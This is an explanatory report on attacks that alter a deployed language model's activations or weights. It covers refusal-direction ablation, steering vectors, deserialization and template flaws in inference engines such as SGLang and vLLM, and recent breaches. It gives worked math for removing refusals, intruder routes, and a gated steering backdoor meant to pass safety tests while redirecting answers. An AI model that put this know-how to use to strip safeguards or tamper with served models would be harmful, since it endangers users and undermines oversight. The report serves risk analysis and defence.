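# Offense and defense when attackers can alter a deployed AI model's activations or weights

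## What does it mean to write to a model's activations?

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which use a stack of layers to predict the next token from the tokens so far. A model's weights are stored numbers, often many billions of them, that stay fixed after training and determine how the model computes. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing a given input, and they are discarded once the answer is finished. An ordinary user sends a prompt and gets text back, without direct access to the weights or activations.

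Write access is the ability to change a model's activations or weights directly. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls the hostile use of this access model tampering and contrasts it with input-space attacks, where the attacker can only look for a prompt that works. Researchers and developers make the same edits for ordinary reasons, such as finding out what a part of a model does or adjusting its style, so the techniques are public and mostly simple.

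### The forward pass

One run through the layers, from tokens to prediction, is a forward pass. It starts with a lookup: an embedding matrix, which is part of the weights, assigns each token a vector, meaning a list of (typically) several thousand numbers. This is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, describe a layer in two steps, with x as the residual stream of one token:

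x̃ = x + Attention(x and the streams of all earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token separately. Both add their results to the token's existing vector. After the last layer, another matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

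The computation inside attention and the MLP is nonlinear, but each ends with a plain matrix multiplication, and most of the algebra below relies on that final step. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) writes a layer's output as the incoming stream plus two products, one weight matrix times an intermediate result from attention and another times an intermediate result from the MLP. Apart from the bias terms that some models have, everything that enters the residual stream comes through a matrix.

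Models learn to refuse harmful requests in a later stage of training, after they have learned to continue internet text. Before that stage, a model will continue a harmful request as readily as a recipe. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, until it follows instructions and declines the harmful ones. Some developers train on sample answers, and others reward the answers that a judge prefers. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b first learns to recall and apply a written safety policy in its chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces before answering), and then a safety-aware judge model scores its answers for further training.

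Safety training adjusts the same weights that do everything else rather than adding a separate refusal mechanism, and whether the model refuses a request depends on the activations the request produces. A chat model without a chain of thought has to decide before the first word of its answer, since starting with "Sure" or "Sorry" already steers the answer toward compliance or refusal. When Yamaguchi and colleagues held the chain of thought fixed in four reasoning models, the outcome varied much less from run to run, so part of the decision happens during the reasoning.

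Arditi and colleagues found a "refusal direction" in each of 13 open chat models, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion weights. This is a direction in activation space whose presence largely determines whether a model declines a request. To find candidates for it, they ran the models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other.

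### Addition and ablation

Two basic operations do most of the work in this field. Addition pushes an activation h along a fixed vector v, with a strength α that the editor chooses:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a steering vector, and a negative α pushes the other way. Ablation removes whatever h contains along one direction. Let r be a vector of length 1 in that direction, and let r·h be the dot product, which multiplies matching entries, sums them, and so measures how far h extends along r. Then

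h′ = h − r(r·h)

For example, suppose the direction is r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the activation vector is h = (2, 1). Their dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so ablation subtracts 2r = (1.2, 1.6) from h and leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The result has no component along r, since its dot product with r is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

Adding αv to the same h instead, with v = r and α = 5, gives (2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5). Anyone who knows v and α can recover (2, 1) exactly by subtracting (3, 4) at the same point in the network. Subtracting αv further along generally won't remove the change, because the next layer's nonlinear steps will have mixed it into other numbers.

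Ablation can't be undone like this. For (5, 5), the dot product with r is 7, so ablation gives (5, 5) − 7r = (0.8, −0.6), the same result as before. The vector (1.4, 0.2) also gives this result, as does every other point on the line through h in the direction r. From (0.8, −0.6) alone, nobody can tell which of these points the model had computed. Ablation discards r·h, which is one number for each token at each place where the edit acts.

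This holds only for complete removal. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) also uses a weaker form that removes a fraction a of the component. With a = 0.5, h = (2, 1) becomes (1.4, 0.2), whose component along r is still 1, and someone who knows a can double that to recover the original 2. Even complete ablation destroys information only in the edited vector, so anyone who still has the prompt and an unedited model can recompute h by running the forward pass again.

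The operations also differ in where people apply them. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at a single layer, for all tokens. They ablate the direction at every layer, after attention and again after the MLP, because the next layer can add back a direction that was removed at the previous one.

### The same edit in the weights

Ablating activations requires code that intervenes in every forward pass. A change to the weights gets the same result once and for all. Suppose x is the residual stream before some matrix W adds its contribution Wz, where z is the intermediate result that W multiplies. Let I be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors as they are, and rrᵀ the matrix that extracts the part along r. Ablating after the addition gives

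(I − rrᵀ)(x + Wz) = (I − rrᵀ)x + (I − rrᵀ)Wz

If every earlier contribution has already had the same treatment, x contains nothing along r and the first term is just x. What remains is x + W′z, with

W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W

So the editor can compute W′ in advance, save it in place of W, and run the model with no extra code. In the two-entry example, a column (2, 1) of W becomes (0.8, −0.6), which contributes nothing along r, whatever number z multiplies it by.

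One unedited matrix is enough to put r back into the residual stream, so Arditi and colleagues edit every matrix that writes to it: the token embedding, the positional embedding where there is one, and the output matrices of attention and the MLP in each layer, along with any output biases. When r is the refusal direction, this edit is called refusal ablation, or abliteration. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that the activation and weight versions are mathematically identical in effect but belong to different threat models. The activation version requires intervening while the model runs, whereas the weight version is saved in the model file and is present in every copy. Like the activation version, the weight version loses information, because the edited matrices no longer contain the part of W that lay along r.

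A constant addition to a layer's output can also be stored in the model's weights, as a change to a bias. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the usual form of a linear layer, Wh + b, where W is a matrix, h is the input, and b is the bias, a stored vector that the layer adds whatever the input. Adding a fixed vector αv to the output gives Wh + (b + αv), which is the same layer with a different bias. This doesn't really conflict with Glass and colleagues' statement that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights", because they are referring to matrices. A matrix times zero is always zero, so no change to W alone can add the same vector for every input. If the model has no bias at that point, the editor has to add one, which changes the model's structure as well as its numbers.

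Xu and colleagues' formula also covers adapters, which are small files of weight changes that people load on top of a base model. LoRA, a common type, replaces W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an arbitrary change to the matrix takes about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 LoRA change takes 65,536, and a steering vector takes 4,096.

### Where the equivalence ends

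An activation edit can be folded into the weights if it is affine, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant. An affine edit can still depend on the input. Ablation, for example, subtracts a different amount from each activation h, and it can be folded into the weights. *WAQS* (2026) takes its steering rule from a quadratic probe, a classifier whose score is a quadratic function of h. The rule pushes each activation along the gradient of that score. Different activations move in different directions, but the gradient of a quadratic function is affine, so this rule can also be folded into the weights.

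*Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (2026) describes a malicious steering component with a gate, a function of the activation that is either 0 or 1. On harmful requests the component strengthens refusal, which is what its users installed it for and are likely to test, but on consumer questions it pushes answers toward a particular brand. No single matrix or bias can jump from 0 to 1 like this gate, but attackers who can only edit weights can still make behaviour conditional by training the model's own nonlinear layers to act as the switch. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studies weight changes of this sort, and assumes an attacker who can rewrite the stored model but never sees the victim's queries, outputs or activations.

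The match is looser still for learned edits. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, show that weight changes and activation changes correspond to first order, meaning when they are small, but larger ones can have different effects. A layer can be written as x + F(x), where x is the incoming stream and F is the MLP. Retraining the MLP's output matrix changes only F(x), whereas an edit after the layer acts on the sum and generally can't treat the two parts separately. In practice the gap can be small. Trained steering applied after the layer came within 0.2 to 0.9 percent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average, while training 0.04 percent as many parameters.

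Prompting resembles activation steering less than either does. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves under fairly mild assumptions that almost surely no prompt reproduces a steered activation. The number of prompts is limited, and each produces one point in a continuous space, so a steering vector nearly always moves the activation to a point that no prompt produces. The theorem only rules out an exact match between internal states. A jailbreak prompt may still produce the same text, so the result doesn't make a closed service safe. It does mean that a successful steering attack is weak evidence that a matching prompt exists.

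Steered states can also be far from natural ones. In experiments reported in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026), effective steering vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. Vectors of natural length had little effect. Xu and colleagues find that stronger pushes move answers further toward the target concept but make them less coherent, so an attacker who needs the output to look normal can't simply increase α.

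### What an attacker may want

Attackers with write access can have three aims: to make answers worse, to remove refusals, or to redirect answers toward something they choose. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) lists matching uses of overwriting weights: lowering accuracy, removing guardrails and embedding hidden behaviour. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goal. Slides by its researcher Vassilev define an availability breakdown as disrupting timely and reliable access to a model, and an integrity violation as causing incorrect output. An OECD summary of the NIST taxonomy mentions misuse violations as an addition for generative AI. In these terms, removing refusals is misuse and redirecting answers violates integrity. Making answers worse can fall under integrity or availability, depending on whether the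 service is still of any use.

What an attacker needs depends on the aim. Making answers worse takes the least knowledge, since random noise in the right place may be enough. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a way to verify that a model ran as intended, includes noise in deep layers among its test attacks and notes that a hardware fault could look the same. Removing refusals requires a direction in activation space or some training examples, and the attacker wants the rest of the model to keep working well. Redirection requires the most care, because the victims read the answers and must not notice the change.

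The same vector can serve different aims. Subtracting the refusal direction from a model's activations makes the model stop refusing harmful requests, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. When Arditi and colleagues added the direction to Google's Gemma 7B, the model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

### Two situations and a balance

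Who gets hurt, and who can still do something about it, depends on where the edited copy runs. An attacker may run their own copy of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, run and change. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this access as unrestricted, covering both weights and internal representations. The attacker is then also the user, and the people harmed are those the unlocked model helps the attacker injure. An intruder may instead harm the users of someone else's service by tampering with it, for instance through a compromised server or through code injected into the inference stack, the software and hardware that load a model and run it for users.

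After a developer releases a model's weights openly, it cannot change or withdraw the copies other people hold. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for downloaded copies of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written. Filters shipped with the weights don't help much either, since whoever holds the weights can switch them off. The operator of a service keeps all these options. If an attacker alters the model, the operator can stop the service, look for the change and reload a clean copy, a version of the weights and serving software known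 to be unaltered.

Either situation can arise with a proprietary or an open model. Someone who steals a proprietary model is in the same position as someone who holds an open-weight one. A company may also download an open model that somebody altered before it reached the company, for example through a hijacked publishing account, and serve it to customers. The customers are then the victims, and the company is the operator who can still withdraw the model.

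People compare the two sides using a term from the study of war, the offense-defense balance. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, relative to the cost of the defender's deployed forces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. For tampering, the useful version compares the resources needed to cause a given harm with those needed to prevent, detect or undo it.

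Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, express the balance as a ratio, D/A, where D is the defender's investment and A is the smallest investment with which an attacker can expect a chosen degree of success. A larger ratio means an easier attack. If a developer spends $1 million on making refusals robust and an attacker can remove them for as little as $1,000, the ratio is 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe also stress that any such balance depends on the objective, the form of conflict and the actors involved. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, goes further. He notes that in cyber conflict "balance" can refer to money, damage, coercion or inconvenience, and doubts that defining a single balance is feasible or even desirable.

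Attackers gain nothing by degrading their own copy of an open model, so the aim that matters most with open weights is removing refusals. An intruder in a hosted service might pursue any of the three aims. Once a model's weights are released, the developer can no longer improve the safeguards inside those copies, while attackers can keep trying for as long as copies exist. If one attacker succeeds, the altered weights can be shared with everyone else. The operator of a service can keep improving its safeguards after an attack begins, and the intruder has to stay unnoticed for the harm to continue. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warns against applying lessons from software security, where disclosing a flaw often favours the defence, to AI research. Software vendors can usually send out a patch, but releasing a corrected version of an open-weight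 model leaves every earlier copy unchanged.

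## How could an attacker get this access?

Someone who wants to change their own copy of an open-weight model only has to download it. Changing a service that other people use is harder. The attacker needs a flaw in the operator's software, a file the operator trusts, working credentials, or a feature the operator offers to customers.

| Route | What the attacker can write | How long a change lasts | Whose requests it affects | What the attacker needs first |
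|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possession of open weights | Everything: weights, activations and serving software | As long as anyone keeps a copy | The attacker's own, and those of anyone who later runs the altered copy | A download and hardware to run the model |
| Code execution on a serving machine | Weights and activations in memory, and sometimes the stored weight files | In memory, until a restart; in a file, until someone replaces it | Those of everyone whose traffic reaches that machine | A flaw within reach, or stolen credentials |
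| Malicious model file, adapter or extension | The weights in the file; if the loading software is flawed, anything the serving process can change | Until the operator removes the file and whatever it installed | Those of everyone who uses the service that loads it | An operator who installs the file |
| Faults induced in memory | A few bits, with little choice of which | Until the software reloads the weights | Those that the affected machine answers | A program that shares memory hardware with the model |
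| Insider | Whatever the job allows, up to everything | Until somebody notices | Up to all users | A post with deployment rights |
| Steering feature for customers | Steering vectors, at the points the provider opens up | While the customer keeps the setting | Normally those of the customer's own users | An account |

Memory faults give the attacker the least control. A program can sometimes flip bits it has no permission to write if it repeatedly reads the memory cells next to them. The fewer flipped bits it takes to break a model, the more useful this is to an attacker.

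An insider's access depends on their job. An engineer who deploys models may be able to replace the weights for every customer, while a colleague in support may have no access. Either way, an insider's change can go through the normal release process with valid credentials, so there is no break-in for security software to detect. An outsider with stolen credentials has much the same advantage. In October 2026, attackers used internal credentials of Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Uber, a customer, traced a theft of driver's licence data to valid credentials it had given Fireworks, and that Uber's alerts never went off.

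Steering features are still rare in commercial serving software, but there is demand for them. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists steering among the uses that now need access to a model's internal states while it serves requests. A provider that sold steering would have to keep each customer's steering vectors separate, because serving software runs requests from several customers in one batch, and a mix-up could apply one customer's vector to another's answers. If the separation works, a malicious customer can mislead only the users of its own product, but it may also be able to switch off refusals in a model it could never download.

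### Serving software that runs what it receives

Most hosted models run inside an inference engine, a program that receives requests, groups them and runs the forward passes. Many operators use the same few open-source engines, such as vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, so a single flaw can expose many services. Most of the recent serious flaws come from treating outside data as instructions.

Unsafe deserialization is a common vulnerability that can give an attacker this access. Programs send objects over a network as bytes, and the receiving program deserializes them, turning the bytes back into objects. Python's pickle format allows those bytes to contain instructions that run during deserialization. This is harmless when the bytes come from a trusted source. But if a server unpickles whatever arrives on an open connection, anyone who can reach the connection can run code on the server without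 logging in.

The security company Oligo found this error in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, and afterwards in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve. Developers had copied code from one project to another. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo published its findings in November 2025 and called the pattern ShadowMQ. All the affected code used the messaging library ZeroMQ, and Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet. Some clearly belonged to production inference servers, but ZeroMQ has many other uses, so the count is a poor measure of how many AI services were vulnerable.

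The mistake has kept recurring. On 30 July 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published note VU#281278 on six flaws in SGLang, most of which an attacker could exploit without logging in. Three let the attacker run code. They are in a function for loading adapters, a function for loading new weights, and an optional component that operators have to switch on. The other three leak credentials, expose local files and internal services, or let an outsider copy the model's weights.

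The functions for loading adapters and weights are designed to let operators change a model while it is running. Even after the pickle error is patched, an outsider who can reach these functions might load their own weights, so CERT/CC's advice to keep such interfaces off untrusted networks and disable unused ones still makes sense.

The flaw that lets outsiders copy the weights matters because, if the model is proprietary, a thief can then remove its refusals in private. Wiz's *CVE-2026-15978*, an entry in a security company's vulnerability database, rates the flaw as a breach of confidentiality with no effect on integrity. That rating is correct for the service, which keeps working as before.

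The security news site The Hacker News (2026), in *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely*, reported another pickle flaw in October. LMCache speeds up inference engines by storing intermediate results for reuse. In one mode, it stores them on a separate server that several model processes share. JFrog, which disclosed the flaw, rated its severity 9.8 out of 10 when other machines can reach that server. Other machines can't reach it by default, but LMCache's example configuration for clusters opens it to the network.

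This case is unusual because the stored results are themselves activations, namely the keys and values that attention computes for each token and uses again when the model processes later tokens. Someone who controlled the cache server could in principle change a model's response to a prompt without accessing the process that runs the model. The change would last as long as the stored entry and affect every request that reused it.

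### Files that carry code

Other flaws work only if the operator loads a file that the attacker has prepared. A chat template is a short script that comes with a model and puts conversations into the format the model requires. According to CERT/CC (2026), SGLang ran these scripts outside a sandbox when it handled reranking requests, which are requests to sort documents by relevance. A template hidden in a downloaded model could therefore run any code on the server. The Hacker News (2026) puts this flaw, CVE-2026-5760, in the same class as earlier ones in vLLM and in llama_cpp_python, a Python package for running models.

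A narrower flaw, CVE-2026-41523, affected only vLLM servers running Python in its optimized mode. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the flaw was in a security check in the code that loads a model's activation function (the nonlinear step in its MLPs, not its activations). The developers had written the check as an assert statement, which Python skips in optimized mode, so a malicious model from a public repository could run code on those servers.

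Developers can fix loaders like these and use file formats that hold only numbers. Neither step protects an operator from harmful numbers, such as those in a poisoned adapter or steering vector.

Extensions are a related risk, because they run next to a model and often have broad permissions. David reports that in the Fireworks case, the attackers used a key that the coding company Cursor had issued to Fireworks to access stored records from Cursor's coding agents, then used credentials in those records to place a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in Cursor's extension marketplace. The model itself was unchanged, but users of such an extension depend on the extension as much as on the model.

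### Why running code gives write access

An operating system stops programs from changing each other's memory, but it doesn't separate pieces of code inside one process. The process that runs a model must load the weights into the graphics processor's memory, and it reads and writes activations there for every token. Code that an attacker gets into this process has the same access, so it can overwrite weights, change activations or add a step to the forward pass.

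The first process an attacker controls may hold only some of the model's layers, or none, because inference engines divide their work among several processes and large models are spread over several graphics processors or machines. This is often a small obstacle. For example, the official container images for LMCache run it as root, the account with full administrative rights, and root can usually access the other processes in the same container.

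Attackers can also get in through memory errors, where a program writes outside the space reserved for the data. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in the llama.cpp component that spreads a model's computation across machines. A missing bounds check lets a client write outside the reserved memory and so crash the server or run code on it.

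How long the damage lasts depends on where the attacker writes. A restart erases changes in memory, because the engine loads the weights again from storage. Changes to the stored files persist through restarts, but making them requires write permission, which a careful operator won't give to the serving process.

### Have patches followed?

Developers have released patches for most of these flaws, though often late. Meta replaced pickle with a safer format in October 2024. By November 2025, Nvidia and Modular had fixed their software, SGLang had incomplete patches, and Sarathi-Serve had none. vLLM switched to a newer engine by default. Oligo Security counts this as a fix, but The Hacker News points out that the old engine still has the flaw.

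vLLM's developers fixed the assert flaw in version 0.22.0. The llama.cpp project released its fix on 24 November 2026, two days before the flaw became public. LMCache had no fixed version when JFrog published its findings on 7 October, and JFrog's advisory gave operators no way to tell whether someone had already attacked them.

SGLang has the worst record of these projects. CERT/CC got no patch from SGLang's maintainers before publishing the chat template flaw in April 2026, and its attempts to coordinate with them failed again before its July note. Fixes came later. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* limits the April flaw to versions before 0.5.11. For the July flaws, *CVE-2026-15971* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives 0.5.15 as the last affected version. Wiz lists fixes for five of the six July flaws, omitting the adapter flaw.

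In October, however, another code-execution flaw appeared. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) lists the affected versions as 0.5.10 through 0.5.22. Operators who had upgraded to versions 0.5.16 through 0.5.22 avoided the April flaw and the listed July ones, but were still vulnerable to this one. With software that changes this fast, keeping the engine off public networks probably protects a service better than quick patching, though doing both is safest.

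### What intruders have done so far

On 8 November 2026 an attacker used a flaw in SGLang to run code on an inference server of NEAR AI, a company that sells private access to open models. NEAR AI (2026) reports that the attacker could have watched the requests the server was processing, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also took the account details of about 100 users and the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 AI agents. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) adds that NEAR AI had not named the flaw or the affected versions, so other operators could not tell whether their own servers had it.

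NEAR AI ran SGLang in a trusted execution environment, which uses hardware to shield a program's memory from whoever operates the machine. The shielding didn't stop the attacker, who got in through SGLang itself. Code running inside SGLang could plausibly have changed the model as well as read the requests, but NEAR AI's report doesn't mention any change to weights or activations.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes an experiment by the security company Dragos. Between July and November, its researchers sent AI providers about two million prompts, each containing a unique web link or credential, and watched for anyone using those links or credentials. They found that attackers had been stealing data from three inference providers for months without the providers noticing. In the largest breach, the attacker had copied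 every request sent during the test periods, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. The attacker must therefore have been copying traffic as it arrived.

The Fireworks attackers got closer to the models. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers reached development machines through a cloud supplier and ran their own workload there. The data they accessed included unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's notice. The company found no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked.

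None of these accounts describes an intruder altering a model's weights or activations. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because there are few cases and the methods of investigation were better suited to finding theft. For instance, a planted credential can show that someone has read a prompt, but not whether they changed the model's answer.

The attackers' motives may explain more. Investigators attributed the first Fireworks breach to a criminal group that was after money, and Fireworks linked its breaches to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to language models and resell it. Greig cites Google's researchers, who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Someone who resells access to a model has good reason to keep the model working. Tampering would be more useful to other attackers, such as a competitor, a state or someone who wants to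 influence what users believe or buy.

### What attack papers assume

Papers on activation attacks usually assume that the attacker already has full access to the model. For example, *Activation Surgery* (Jenny, Dentan and colleagues, 2026) assumes full access to the weights, the runtime environment and all intermediate states. It excludes fine-tuning to study what an attacker with little data and computing power could do.

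In one attack, the attacker takes a harmful prompt and writes a harmless "twin" that differs from it by as few tokens as possible. The model processes both. At each layer, the attacker compares the activation vectors for the last token of each prompt. Where entries differ by more than a threshold, the attacker moves the harmful prompt's entries toward the twin's. The next layer computes from the altered vector, and the attacker then intervenes again, so the signal that leads to refusal never builds up.

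Jenny and colleagues tried 32 settings for each of 520 harmful prompts on Meta's Llama-4-Scout. An AI judge sorted and ranked the answers, and a person read the best three. The attack success rate was 30 percent. This measure is stricter than many in the field because they counted only answers that someone could act on, while other papers often count anything that isn't a refusal. The rate also reflects the best of 32 attempts per prompt, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

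An attacker who holds the weights can do all this, because they know the question and can wait for a good answer. An intruder in a hosted service can't write a twin for a request that a customer hasn't sent yet. Even if code execution gave the intruder all the access that Jenny and colleagues assume, their method would be of little use for tampering with other people's requests.

Raza, Matyunin and colleagues (2026), in *Amnesia*, assume similar access, but their attack needs less. The attacker looks for a layer where the activations, decoded into words, start to include terms such as "illegal". The attacker needs only a few keywords to extract a vector at that layer, and then subtracts a multiple of it slightly earlier in the network for every request. Because the vector is prepared only once, the attack would carry over to requests the attacker has never seen. Raza and colleagues consider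 the method of Arditi and colleagues impractical for attackers because it depends on large, curated collections of prompts. That seems overstated, because Arditi and colleagues computed their candidate directions from 256 instructions.

If the service runs an open-weight model, an intruder can find the refusal direction beforehand on their own copy and bring just the direction, which is only a few thousand numbers, to the victim's machine. If the model is proprietary, the intruder has to find the direction on the compromised server or steal the weights first.

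Activation edits are also more awkward in production engines than in a laboratory. Researchers tend to use hooks, functions that run between the parts of a model and can read or replace the data passing through. Yu and colleagues explain that ordinary hooks interfere with the compiled code that makes production engines fast, and can force the engines to run in a slower mode. They wrote about 11,000 lines of code to avoid this problem in their tool, DMI-Lib, which only reads activations. It slows online serving by about 6 percent on average, and comparable tools add between 2 and 15 times as much delay.

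An intruder who edits activations with ordinary hooks may slow the service enough for the operator to investigate. Editing the weights avoids this problem because it adds no code to the forward pass. For an intruder who can do either and wants the same change for every user, the weights are the better target.

### Does an intruder need activations at all?

An intruder who can run code on a server can usually intercept every request and answer. They could replace the output text directly, so it isn't obvious why they would bother changing the model.

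An attacker doesn't need access to activations or weights for many purposes. Stealing prompts requires only a copy of the incoming traffic, as in the Dragos case. An intruder can take a service down by stopping the process. A line of code that edits the finished text can put the same link in every answer more simply and reliably than a steering vector. An attacker can also change the request instead of the answer. Dragos found a seller on an AI marketplace who added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

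The objection is somewhat weaker when a false answer has to fit the question. Suppose an intruder wants a shopping assistant to favour one brand. Fixed text would look out of place in most conversations, so the intruder needs a new answer each time. The intruder could send the conversation to another model, but that costs money, adds delay and creates outgoing traffic that the operator might spot. With a steering vector, the victim's own model writes the answers.

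A hidden instruction in the prompt does that too, and is probably the strongest alternative to steering, but it takes more computation. A model with 8 billion weights performs about 16 billion operations per token, so 1,000 extra tokens require about 16 trillion, whereas adding a vector of 4,096 numbers at one layer takes 4,096 additions per token. Caching can remove most of this difference if the hidden tokens are always the same, but the model may still refuse the instruction or mention it to the user. Strong steering, however, makes answers less coherent, as Xu and colleagues found.

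An intruder who wants to stay unnoticed will leave most answers alone, and needs a way to pick out the rest. Searching for keywords misses paraphrases and other languages. A small classifier that reads activations can do better with little extra computation, because the model has already done most of the processing. Yu and colleagues cite research in which such classifiers monitored high-stakes conversations with far less computation than a second language model would need. The same classifier could trigger a change to the output text, so the intruder benefits from reading activations but doesn't have to write to them.

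Only changes to weights have the advantage of persistence. A hook that edits activations is extra code in the serving software, like code that edits answers, so reinstalling that software removes either one. An altered weight file contains no suspicious code, and it can stay in place after the operator has fixed the flaw and changed every password, unless somebody compares it with a clean copy or replaces it. In its list of steps taken after its breach, NEAR AI includes new credentials, a fix on all its servers and a full forensic review, but doesn't say whether anyone checked or reloaded the model.

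The objection also assumes that the attacker can run code, which several of the routes don't allow. Someone who publishes a poisoned adapter in a safe file format, flips bits in memory or uses a steering feature can't edit the output text directly and can only change the model's computation. People who unlock their own copy of an open-weight model would gain nothing by replacing its output, because they want answers they can't write themselves.

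## How small a change breaks a model's behaviour?

Someone who runs their own copy of a model can change as much of it as they like, but an attacker limited to a steering vector or a few bits of memory needs a small change to have a large effect. A change can be small in that it alters few numbers, moves the activations only a short distance, or takes little knowledge to find. Some of the best-known attacks are small by one of these measures and very large by another.

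These changes can also do different kinds of damage. A model may write gibberish, give fluent but wrong answers, or fluently help with requests it should refuse. Gibberish is enough for an intruder who wants to ruin a service, but it's useless to someone trying to stop their own copy from refusing requests.

### Removing one direction

The standard example of a small change is the refusal ablation that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. They subtracted average activations to get a candidate direction for each layer at each token between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the answer. They tested every candidate on 32 new harmful instructions and 32 new harmless ones, and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and best caused them when added, as long as the model otherwise behaved much as before.

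They then tested the weight version of the edit on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark that uses a classifier model to decide whether an attack worked. These are the attack success rates for the two model families they compared on it:

| Model | No edit | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
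| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

A system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before every conversation, made a large difference for Llama-2 but little for Qwen. Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety rules, but further tests suggested that its wording doesn't explain the whole gap. Someone running their own copy can leave the system prompt out, so the right-hand column applies to open weights. An intruder who swaps only the weights of a hosted service does not remove the operator's system prompt, which would have stopped most of the harmful answers from a model like Llama-2.

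The edited models complied fluently with harmful requests and lost very little general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Llama-3 70B scored 79.9 percent before the edit and 79.8 percent after it. Across all the ability tests, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had any score outside the 99 percent confidence interval of the original. Scores fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the largest model of each family lost between 1 and 3.5 points. Its questions cover conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models learn to refuse. The whole procedure cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights and, unlike fine-tuning, needed no examples of harmful answers.

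Some prompt attacks may work by suppressing the same refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues studied only one adversarial suffix in one small model, Qwen 1.8B. An adversarial suffix is a string of apparently meaningless text that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The suffix drew attention away from the request, and the activations then contained about as little of the refusal direction as they do for harmless requests.

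*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 papers, by Wollschläger and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues, which argue that several directions control refusal rather than one. This is compatible with the 2024 results of Arditi and colleagues, since removing one of several directions may be enough to stop most refusals. Arditi and colleagues described their work as an existence proof and left open whether the direction stands for refusal or for something like "harm" or "danger". Their 13 models answered without a separate stage of reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that in newer models that reason first, part of the decision to refuse happens in the chain of thought, so the 2024 success rates may not carry over.

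### Random directions

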